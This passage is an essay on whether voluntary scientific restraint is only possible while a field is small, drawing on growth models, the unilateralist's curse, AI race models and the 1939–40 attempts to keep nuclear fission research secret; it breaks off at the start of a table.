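# Is Research Restraint Possible Only While a Field Is Young?

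## What is a restraint window?

Researchers sometimes decide not to do or publish work because of the harm it might cause. A restraint window is the period in which enough of the people able to do such work could still agree to hold back. The British cosmologist Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, briefly described the idea, though not under that name, in his lecture *Dark Material* (2006). He looked back to the mid-1970s, when molecular biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments. Scientists observed that halt universally, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Rees said a voluntary moratorium, meaning an agreed halt to a stated kind of research, "will be harder to achieve today" because the academic community was far larger and competition, sharpened by commercial pressure, was more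 intense. He said the consensus would also have to be worldwide. If one country regulated alone, its most dynamic researchers and companies would move to a more permissive one, as Rees thought was already happening in stem cell research.

Rees offered no figures for any of this. Some years later, he put the point more strongly in the conference paper *Existential Risks*, where he called self-regulation on the 1970s pattern far less likely and feared that "anything that can be done will be done, somewhere". In 2006 he had called the same thought "exceedingly dangerous", whether or not it was true, because it saps the will to try.

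Filled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The number of people working in a field grows roughly exponentially.
2. As the field grows, so does the number of capable groups: laboratories, companies or states that could carry out the restricted work themselves.
3. Agreement gets harder as capable groups multiply.
4. Restraint must therefore come early or not at all.

Rees asserted the third step, and its "harder" is a much weaker claim than the "not at all" of the fourth. His remark has also been treated as stronger evidence than it is. *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace's case study of the 1975 meeting where biologists settled how to resume the postponed work, lists the field's small size among the factors that seemed to matter, but it cites only Rees's suspicion as support. Far more data support the first step.

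### How fields grow

A growth curve plots the number of researchers, laboratories or papers in a field against time. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1951) drew two influential ones. The first counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts* from 1900 onwards, and the second covered a more specialised subject, the papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Between the world wars the physics literature grew exponentially, doubling about every ten or eleven years.

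A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous rate g reaches N₀e^(gt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g. If a field has ten capable laboratories and their number grows at 7% a year, the doubling time is 0.693/0.07, or 9.9 years, and the field will have about 20 laboratories after one decade, 41 after two and 82 after three.

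Counts of papers do not directly measure the number of researchers, and Price warned that such a measurement is easier to make than to interpret. He linked the two by assuming that a field's yearly output is proportional to the number of people working in it, which his rough calculations supported for then-recent years. On that assumption, exponential growth means that a field attracts newcomers in proportion to its activity. Price later proposed a mechanism for this growth in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965). He estimated that the average paper receives one citation a year and that about twelve citations go into each new paper, so the number of papers grows by around 8% a year.

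The regularity has held reasonably well. In 1965 Price gave doubling times of 10 to 15 years for the literature and manpower of science. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), which fits curves to publication counts in several large databases, estimates doubling times since 1945 of 12.9 years for the physical and technical sciences and 14.8 for the life sciences. But these rates are for broad areas, and Price made an exception for the birth of a field, where he saw "obvious anomalies". This is a problem for the argument, because the birth of a field is when the restraint window should be open. A doubling time of 13 years for physical science as a whole is a poor guide to how long only a few people will be able to use a new technique.

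Growth also stops. Price joked in 1963 that another hundredfold expansion would leave "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", a line reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*. Growth under a ceiling is usually modelled with the logistic, or S-shaped, curve, in which the growth rate shrinks as the field fills up: dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the ten laboratories above would grow to 18 after one decade, 31 after two and 48 after three, compared with 82 after three decades of unchecked growth. Price calculated that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, however high the ceiling. Under the logistic equation, a field grows from roughly a quarter of its ceiling to three quarters in the three doubling times around the midpoint.

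Step 4 depends heavily on where the ceiling lies. If a field levels off at eight capable groups, and eight can still agree, its window need never close. Specialised fields do level off. The literature on determinants doubled every 11.8 years from a single paper in 1760 until about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant amount each year. Price took this to mean that a steady number of people were working on a topic the research front had left behind. Dangerous work is usually specialised in this way, so the growth of science as a whole does not determine how many people will end up doing it.

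A ceiling on scientific growth in the leading countries would help restraint less than a worldwide ceiling. Price thought in 1965 that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950, while developing countries kept the world total on course. He expected a period in which no great country would hold a majority of the world's scientific capital. If he was right, capable groups would keep spreading to more countries after growth in the old centres slowed, making it harder to reach the worldwide consensus that Rees stressed was needed.

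Step 2 needs its own correction because a field's core of prolific authors grows more slowly than its membership. Price found that about half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, that is 100 people. If the field grows a hundredfold, the core grows only tenfold, so the core takes twice as long to double as the whole field. Prolific authors are not the same as capable groups, and an obscure laboratory may be able to do an experiment that the leading ones have renounced. Even so, inferring the number of capable groups from the size of the field will probably overestimate how fast that number rises.

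### Collingridge's dilemma

An older argument also favours acting early, for different reasons. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it; once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but the car is very hard to change.

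Entrenchment makes a technology hard to control late in its development. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that Collingridge named other obstacles too: competition between firms or states, dogmatism among experts, and scale, by which he meant long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on special infrastructure. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the late-stage problem in political terms, as the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

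None of these obstacles is a count of researchers. Collingridge was concerned with the users of a technology and the money sunk in it, Rees with the people who can do the work. Suppose three companies make a device on which millions of customers depend. Withdrawing it would be painful, yet three signatures would halt further development. Now suppose that two hundred university laboratories can do an experiment that has no commercial use at all. Nothing is entrenched, and by Rees's reasoning agreement is already difficult. (Collingridge's own remedy, a preference for decisions that are cheap to reverse, answers the first case much better than the second.)

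The two arguments fit together in one respect. Rees's explains why a restraint window closes, and Collingridge's suggests that it may open late. People need some reason to think the work dangerous before they will give it up, so if evidence of harm arrives after many groups have become able to do the work, there may be no window at all. The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem by not waiting for evidence. In their letter, which Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) reprints, they admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

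The UCLA article treats hazards that arise from research itself as a partial exception to Collingridge's rule. Knowledge of the danger is especially poor in such cases, but control is unusually strong, because public funders can attach conditions to their grants and the researchers form small, closely connected networks. These networks loosen as they grow, but a funder on whom a thousand laboratories depend can still restrain all of them with one decision. Such a funder is a chokepoint, a place through which many researchers must pass. Where a chokepoint exists, step 3 is much weaker, because the laboratories no longer have to agree among themselves.

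### Withholding, pausing and renouncing

How much a field's growth matters also depends on what the field has to give up. The mildest demand is that researchers do the work but leave some or all of the results unpublished. Rees's example in the later paper is a group who made an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible and were pressed to remove details from their publication. Such secrecy lasts only until someone else finds the same thing. People have also opposed it on principle for centuries. In *Censoring science* (2006), a reply to Rees published in the *Guardian* that June and posted on Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security researcher cited John Wilkins, who wrote in 1641 that if people concealed every invention liable to abuse, no art or science would remain lawful. This objection is strong against a general policy of secrecy but weaker against leaving a few lines out of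 one paper.

Timing also makes secrecy difficult, because ideas tend to appear before most of a field's researchers arrive. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) covers twenty-five years of publications in one research area of sociology. About a third of the area's innovations came when only 5% of its eventual authors had published. One small area of sociology is thin evidence for the laboratory sciences, but if they follow a similar pattern, researchers who start keeping secrets when their field first feels crowded will already have published many of the ideas they would have wanted to hide.

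A pause stops specific experiments for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In the 1974 letter, eleven scientists asked colleagues everywhere to defer two types of experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. Other research in the field continued, and those who complied could expect to do the deferred experiments later.

Renouncing a goal offers no such prospect. Rees was referring to renunciation when he spoke of doors that scientists could open but should leave closed. In a current example, dozens of leading researchers have warned against making mirror life, organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in nature. Renunciation is the demand most vulnerable to a field's growth, because it has no end date. At the post-war growth rate of the life sciences, a field grows by about 5% during a one-year pause. Over 44 years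 it grows eightfold, and most of the people who must then keep the promise had no part in making it. However, a goal that nobody is close to reaching may be easy to give up, whereas a pause interrupts experiments planned for next month.

### What "young and small" runs together

Rees compared the 1970s with 2006. Over that period, molecular biology aged, grew, spread to new countries and developed an industry, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes made agreement harder. It is therefore necessary to separate four properties of a field: its age, the number of capable groups in it, its social cohesion and its commercial stake.

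Age is the easiest to measure but the least plausible cause. The passage of time does not itself prevent an agreement, and it may help by giving people a chance to learn what the dangers are. An old field can also be small. Price's curve for the study of determinants implies fewer than 1,200 papers in total after 120 years.

The argument depends on the number of capable groups, which depends heavily on how broadly one defines the field. The UCLA article warns about labels such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, which bundle together activities with quite different risks. A count for the whole bundle can run to many thousands even when only a handful of groups have the equipment, money or skill for the step that causes concern, so the useful count is of groups capable of that step.

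Cohesion is the degree to which researchers know one another, talk, and care what the others think of them. Price found that papers at the research front fall into clusters whose papers cite one another heavily, and that each cluster is the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. A field that grows from 100 authors to 1,000 may therefore split into ten groups with weak ties between them, and an understanding reached within one group has no natural way to spread to the other nine. A small field can also lack cohesion if its few members are bitter rivals or work for hostile governments.

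Commercial stake is the money that people expect to lose by holding back. Some versions of the window argument rest on it alone. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a report on a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, the zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2025) argues that people should debate whether to develop a technology, or even invent it, before it becomes a commercial reality. He thinks it is too late to do much once large financial interests have arrived, and he gives AI as his example. Paul Berg, who led the 1974 appeal, similarly advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved. Yet Berg also told Grace that companies later followed the gene-splicing safety rules more faithfully than almost any university, although the rules did not bind them. They had plants and laboratories in the middle of towns, and they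 could not risk the neighbours finding out that they had ignored the precautions.

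## Why would growth make restraint harder?

The simplest reason is that a larger field has more groups that could break an agreement to hold back. Suppose that N capable groups have made such an agreement, that one defection ruins it, and that each group defects with probability p whatever the others do. The agreement then survives with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 2%, the chance of survival is about 82% with ten groups, about 13% with a hundred, and about two in a billion with a thousand.

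An agreement has an even chance of holding when (1 − p)^N = ½, or N ≈ 0.69/p for small p. At 2%, that is about 34 groups. If a field starts with ten capable groups and their number doubles every two years, it reaches 34 in 1.78 doublings, or about 3.6 years. An agreement made after that is more likely to fail than to hold. Making every group twice as reliable helps little, because halving p to 1% raises the threshold to 69 groups, which the field reaches just one doubling later, after 5.6 years. Slower growth helps more. If the number of capable groups grew only as fast as the literature of the physical sciences, which doubles every 12.9 years, ten groups would take about 23 years to become 34.

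So far, p has been the chance that a group defects at any point during the agreement. If 2% is instead the risk in each year, the chance that all N groups hold back for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). Ten groups are then as likely to last ten years as a hundred groups are to last one, and the agreement will eventually fail even if the field never grows. Growth makes failure likely to come sooner and within a shorter span of time. If the number of groups stays at ten, the chance of failure reaches 50% after 3.4 years and 95% after nearly 15. If it starts at ten and doubles every two years, those times fall to 2.3 and 5.2 years.

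The 2% is only an illustration, but the physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to measure something similar for secrets. His *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) estimates the yearly chance that any one person leaks, using three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal in the FBI's forensic laboratory. His lowest estimate was about four in a million. At that rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only 251 could keep it for fifty years at the same risk. His highest estimate was about 60 times greater. Grimes counted whole workforces as if everyone knew the secret, which lowers the estimate, and used only secrets that failed, which may raise it. The estimates also describe people who already know something, so they apply better to withholding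 results than to forgoing experiments.

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, let the number of people involved in a hypothetical cover-up grow. A cover-up by public health bodies alone would have an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks and a 95% chance after 740. When he added the rapidly growing body of COVID-19 researchers, the times fell to 50 and 97 weeks, which removed most of the long period in which the secret might have survived by luck.

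### The most optimistic group decides

A group that defects need not be greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) assume that every agent wants only the common good. An initiative has a true value V*, the same whoever undertakes it, and each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error. When V* is negative, an agent wrongly goes ahead if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero. If each agent acts on its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to be further above V* when there are more agents.

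They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item buys it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

In the model, p is the chance that an agent thinks the work worthwhile. If errors are normally distributed, p depends on how harmful the work is compared with the spread of people's judgements. If V* lies one standard deviation below zero, p is 16%, and four agents are enough to make the chance of a mistake about 50%. At two standard deviations, p is 2.3% and reaching 50% takes 30 agents. At three, p is 0.13% and it takes more than 500.

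This changes the conclusion of the earlier arithmetic, because a moderate gain in clarity reduces p by much more than half. If better evidence halves the errors in people's judgements while a field grows from four capable groups to 30, the chance that they all hold back stays about the same. Estimates should vary most while a technology is new, for the reason Collingridge gave, so a field may have a better chance of restraint some years after it begins than at the start.

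The curse also depends on agents who trust their own estimates without adjusting them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a thoughtful agent would adjust. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, which would probably mean the others think the work is a bad idea, so it should lower its own estimate. But it cannot simply defer to their inaction, because they may be holding back for the same reason. The post describes a solution in which agents who think the work is good go ahead only some of the time.

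Suppose 15 groups are each right three times out of four about whether a paper would do harm, and that harm and benefit are equally likely beforehand and equally important. If each group follows its own impression, a harmful paper appears 99% of the time. By the post's formulas, groups that take into account that the others haven't published will publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, but they will also suppress a good one 18% of the time. For these groups, growth hardly changes the risk of a harmful paper in this example, which is 44% with three groups and approaches 42% as the number rises. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

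Real people seem to fall somewhere between naive and thoughtful. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, including scenarios for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Participants usually acted too readily on what they knew, without enough regard for what others might know. Fear of sole responsibility for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. If scientists behave similarly, p rises as the group grows and responsibility spreads, so (1 − p)^N with a fixed p understates how much growth weakens restraint.

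Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents pool their information, raise their own threshold for acting or defer to a group decision, as scientists did when they halted gene-splicing experiments in 1974. They also consider the objection that many acts people now admire, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, defied the judgement of most of those who could have done the same. This is a good reason to doubt that restraint is always wise, but larger groups are still more likely to see defection, because they are more likely to include someone who will act against the majority's judgement, whether an Ellsberg or an Austin.

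### Racing

In many fields people care a great deal about who acts, unlike in the unilateralist's curse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the researchers meant it to apply to other technologies with a large prize for being first.

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

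Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), but if that value is above 1, the team chooses full safety. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, so it takes less care.

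The results change with what the teams know. The formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Capabilities a team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams never reduce the danger when capabilities are either wholly unknown or wholly public. They can reduce it only if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and only once skill matters enough. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the more teams there are, the less likely the best one is to be weak. But at this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only when µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%, so this exception is little comfort.

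Hostility between teams can increase the risk as much as adding teams does. When nobody knows any capabilities, safety depends only on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so halving either has the same effect. With µ at 1, two teams that hate each other (e = 1) run a 50% risk of disaster, while five fairly friendly ones (e = 0.2) run no risk. Small numbers also don't guarantee that the parties will reach an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse wherever any one party can block a joint decision. The United Nations Security Council has often deadlocked even though only its five permanent members have vetoes.

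Every team in the race model must race, so the model describes how carefully teams work once they are all committed, not whether they will hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports the same tendency in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed.

There is some evidence for this in ordinary science too. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. The structures with the most scientific potential attracted the most competition, and researchers completed them faster but less well. These effects were weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. In Hill and Stein's model, rivals enter because a project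 is promising. A dangerous experiment that could produce a famous result might therefore draw many competitors even in a small field, while a dull one might draw hardly any in a large field.

### How many decisions are there?

The chance that everyone holds back is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one decision-maker goes ahead and N is the number of independent decision-makers. N may be far smaller than the number of laboratories. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories depend on ten funders, and that each funder decides for the hundred laboratories it supports. If each funder has a 2% chance of going ahead, the chance that everyone holds back is 82%. It would be almost zero if all 1,000 laboratories decided independently with the same 2% chance.

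Statisticians calculate the effective number of independent voices in a group as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of voices and ρ is the average correlation between pairs. For the thousand laboratories in ten obedient blocks, the formula gives exactly ten. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI models that judged the same language tasks. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not have raised that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

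The formula is designed for averages, so putting its result into (1 − p)^N gives only a rough idea of how often all N groups will hold back. A simpler example shows the effect of a common influence. Suppose that four times out of five a persuasive warning makes every group hold back, and that the fifth time it fails and each group defects with a probability of 10%. The average p is still 2%, but a hundred groups all hold back about 80% of the time, instead of the 13% that (1 − p)^N gives. Growth beyond the first few dozen groups barely changes this figure, which is still about 80% for a thousand groups.

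Even a modest common influence can make shared errors far more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 advisers, each wrong 30% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that drive their answers, it happens about once in 2,000. Engineers face a related problem with machines whose parts tend to be reliable or unreliable together because they share materials, manufacture and an operating environment, as Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues explain in *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017).

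However, judgements that depend on one another can all be wrong for the same reason. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a majority that takes its opinion from a single guru. Its agreement amounts to one judgement, no matter how many people share it. Similarly, if a thousand laboratories hold back because one funder told them to, they are all exposed to that funder's mistakes, and all may start work when it changes its mind.

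A chokepoint must also cover nearly everybody. According to *Neglected Disease Research and Development*, a survey of research funding, twelve organisations provided around 80% of the world's spending on new products for neglected diseases. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 laboratories, where 800 answered to twelve funders and the other 200 to nobody, this kind of concentration would cut the number of separate decisions from 1,000 to 212. If each decision carried a 2% chance of going ahead with the research, the chance that all would hold back would still be only 1.4%.

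N counts only capable groups, and these may not be typical of their field. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some agents can't undertake an initiative because they had earlier judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means to do it. When sceptics drop out this way, N falls but the average p among the remaining groups rises.

### When one defection is enough

A single defection is enough to defeat restraint in some kinds of work but not in others. Lewis and colleagues mention the team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Once the team had published, other researchers' restraint could no longer keep the information out of circulation. For irreversible acts like this, the right measure is (1 − p)^N, the chance that nobody defects.

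The formula is too strict where causing the harm requires many groups or where the aim is only to gain time. With a hundred groups and p at 2%, two will defect on average, and there is a 98% chance that no more than five will. If the aim was to slow a line of research while others work on safeguards, an agreement that 98 groups keep may be a success, although it counts as a failure under the formula. This assumes that the other groups do not decide, after the first few defections, that they have nothing left to protect.

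Later checks can make a mistaken decision less serious. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that a computer screen has flagged for side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist partly to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks existing institutions often manage the curse this way, and that it is most serious for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. This complicates the case for acting early, because a young field may have few capable groups but also has few of the institutions that would make one group's error survivable.

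### What the cases should show

If restraint fails because groups decide independently, its success should depend much more on how many groups can do the restricted step than on the size or age of the field. Short pauses should be more likely to hold than open-ended promises. Restraint should start to fail when one group breaks it while most others still comply. If the unilateralist's curse is at work, that group will sincerely believe that the work is worth doing or that its colleagues have exaggerated the danger. Restraint should hold better where the harm is obvious or where the groups assessed it together.

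Two or three groups would be enough to start a race if each feared the others' success, and several might give up their precautions at about the same time. Reducing the number of groups would help less than reducing the hostility between them.

Where a funder, journal, supplier or law controls the research, restraint should survive a good deal of growth, and the first breach should come from a group outside that control. All these models would have the most trouble explaining a case in which hundreds of unconnected groups gave up something tempting for decades, even though they disagreed about the danger.

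## Why did nuclear secrecy fail in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

Physicists tried twice to keep research on uranium fission out of print. The first attempt, in the spring of 1939, depended on a handful of laboratories and collapsed within a month. In June 1940, when far more had been published and more people were working on fission, American physicists stopped publishing their sensitive results almost completely. This is the opposite of what we would expect if restraint gets harder as a field grows. The main account of both attempts is Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on private papers and interviews.

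### Szilard's proposal

In London in 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each of the two could strike another nucleus, and the number of reactions would double at every step. Szilard knew of no such element, but he wanted physicists to be ready for one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he sent F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, a plan for nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected little support, because many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

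The field was very small before fission was discovered. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction, according to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). But the people whose agreement Szilard needed saw no need for secrecy. British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also disliked secrecy in science, and his patent made them suspect that he wanted money. Szilard himself lost heart, and at the end of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because one of his candidate elements had proved hopeless (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

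That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. When the news reached New York in January 1939, Szilard cabled London to ignore his letter. By Ord's account, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in Berkeley each thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week. John Dunning's group at Columbia University took a vow of silence, and on 27 January he wrote in his notebook that they would keep their work "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy might mean internationally. But Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had announced the European discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and the city's *Evening Star* put it on the front page on 28 January. Physicists had barely a week in which they took the idea of a chain reaction seriously and could still have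 kept it to themselves.

### The cables of 1939

Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction needs each fission to release enough to cause at least one more. The measurement was difficult because splitting any uranium took a great many neutrons, and the few new ones were hard to pick out among them. The French team believed that laboratories everywhere were trying, but Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, at Columbia. That count may be slightly low, because Badash and colleagues quote letters from February in which Ernest Lawrence, the director of the Berkeley laboratory, mentioned that Luis Alvarez was looking for neutrons too.

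Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if physicists in New York decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

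The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was a basic duty of science, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper arrived, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if Columbia kept withholding its results, because the Americans would see the French results while the French would not see theirs.

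On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they could do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Support came quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promised theirs and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

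Joliot's group answered in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but "comes too late". They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had already told the press about the Carnegie group's work. This was a misunderstanding, because the Carnegie physicists had seen only a few stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. But a later Science Service report had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming the Carnegie result, and Weart thinks the French had very probably seen it. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot replied that he would publish.

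His group later recalled several other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. The group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and thought that losing credit for their discoveries could cost them the money to develop it. They also doubted that copies of papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Above all, they could scarcely believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. They might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. The US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a simpler explanation, that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before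 all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, he thought the Americans had already broken the silence they were asking of him.

The French decision to publish partly fits the unilateralist's curse. The French went ahead while most other groups were still willing to wait, and they sincerely thought the danger remote. But they also doubted that their rivals would hold back, and they risked being beaten to publication if they waited alone. Publishing first mattered more to them than seeing American results, which Szilard had assumed would be their main concern.

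On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The journal published the estimate on 22 April, and scientists and governments reacted within days. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. On 29 April a government conference decided to secure the country's uranium. In Britain, George Thomson alerted his government, which began asking about the uranium held in Belgium.

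Weart seems too generous in saying that the plan came within an inch of success. The existence of the neutrons was already public, and any laboratory that repeated the work would soon have estimated their number. The other participants had so far given up very little to keep their promises. French agreement would probably have delayed the start of the German programme, perhaps by months, but it seems unlikely to have kept the number secret for long.

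### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. In January 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner reviewed the subject in *Reviews of Modern Physics*. His article had 133 references, some from before the discovery of fission, according to The Science Bookstore's *Turner's bibliographic review of nuclear fission 1934–1940* (2013).

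Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. He asked Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's new uranium committee, to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. The committee did nothing. At its meeting in late April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already started in February, when he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

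In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, devised a more effective system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and long talks with Szilard and the Princeton physicist Eugene Wigner had convinced him of the danger. He proposed censorship at a meeting of the Academy's National Research Council, which set up a committee to control publication in all fields of possible military interest. Breit chaired the uranium subcommittee and wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him any potentially sensitive fission papers before printing them. He would then mail the papers to the subcommittee's members. The subcommittee approved harmless papers for publication and showed the rest only to selected researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public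 spirit.

On 15 June, while Breit was still setting this up, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, because neptunium is a step on the way to plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen what their work had to do with fission, and they weren't defying anybody. This kind of failure does not appear in models where every group weighs the danger and decides. A promise to withhold dangerous papers would not have prevented it, but a committee that read manuscripts from every laboratory might have.

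The censorship was complete within a few weeks, about eighteen months before the United States entered the war. The Smyth Report describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and the scientists' cooperation as complete.

### What was left to hide

By 1940 it was publicly known that fission might produce a bomb, and newspapers had discussed the possibility for a year. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge had published a review in which he calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. The British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow wrote that making the bomb posed no ethical problem because every large laboratory would reach the same results. But a bomb required many separate discoveries, and Weart lists which of them were published at the time.

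| Finding | Date | Who had it | Published then? |
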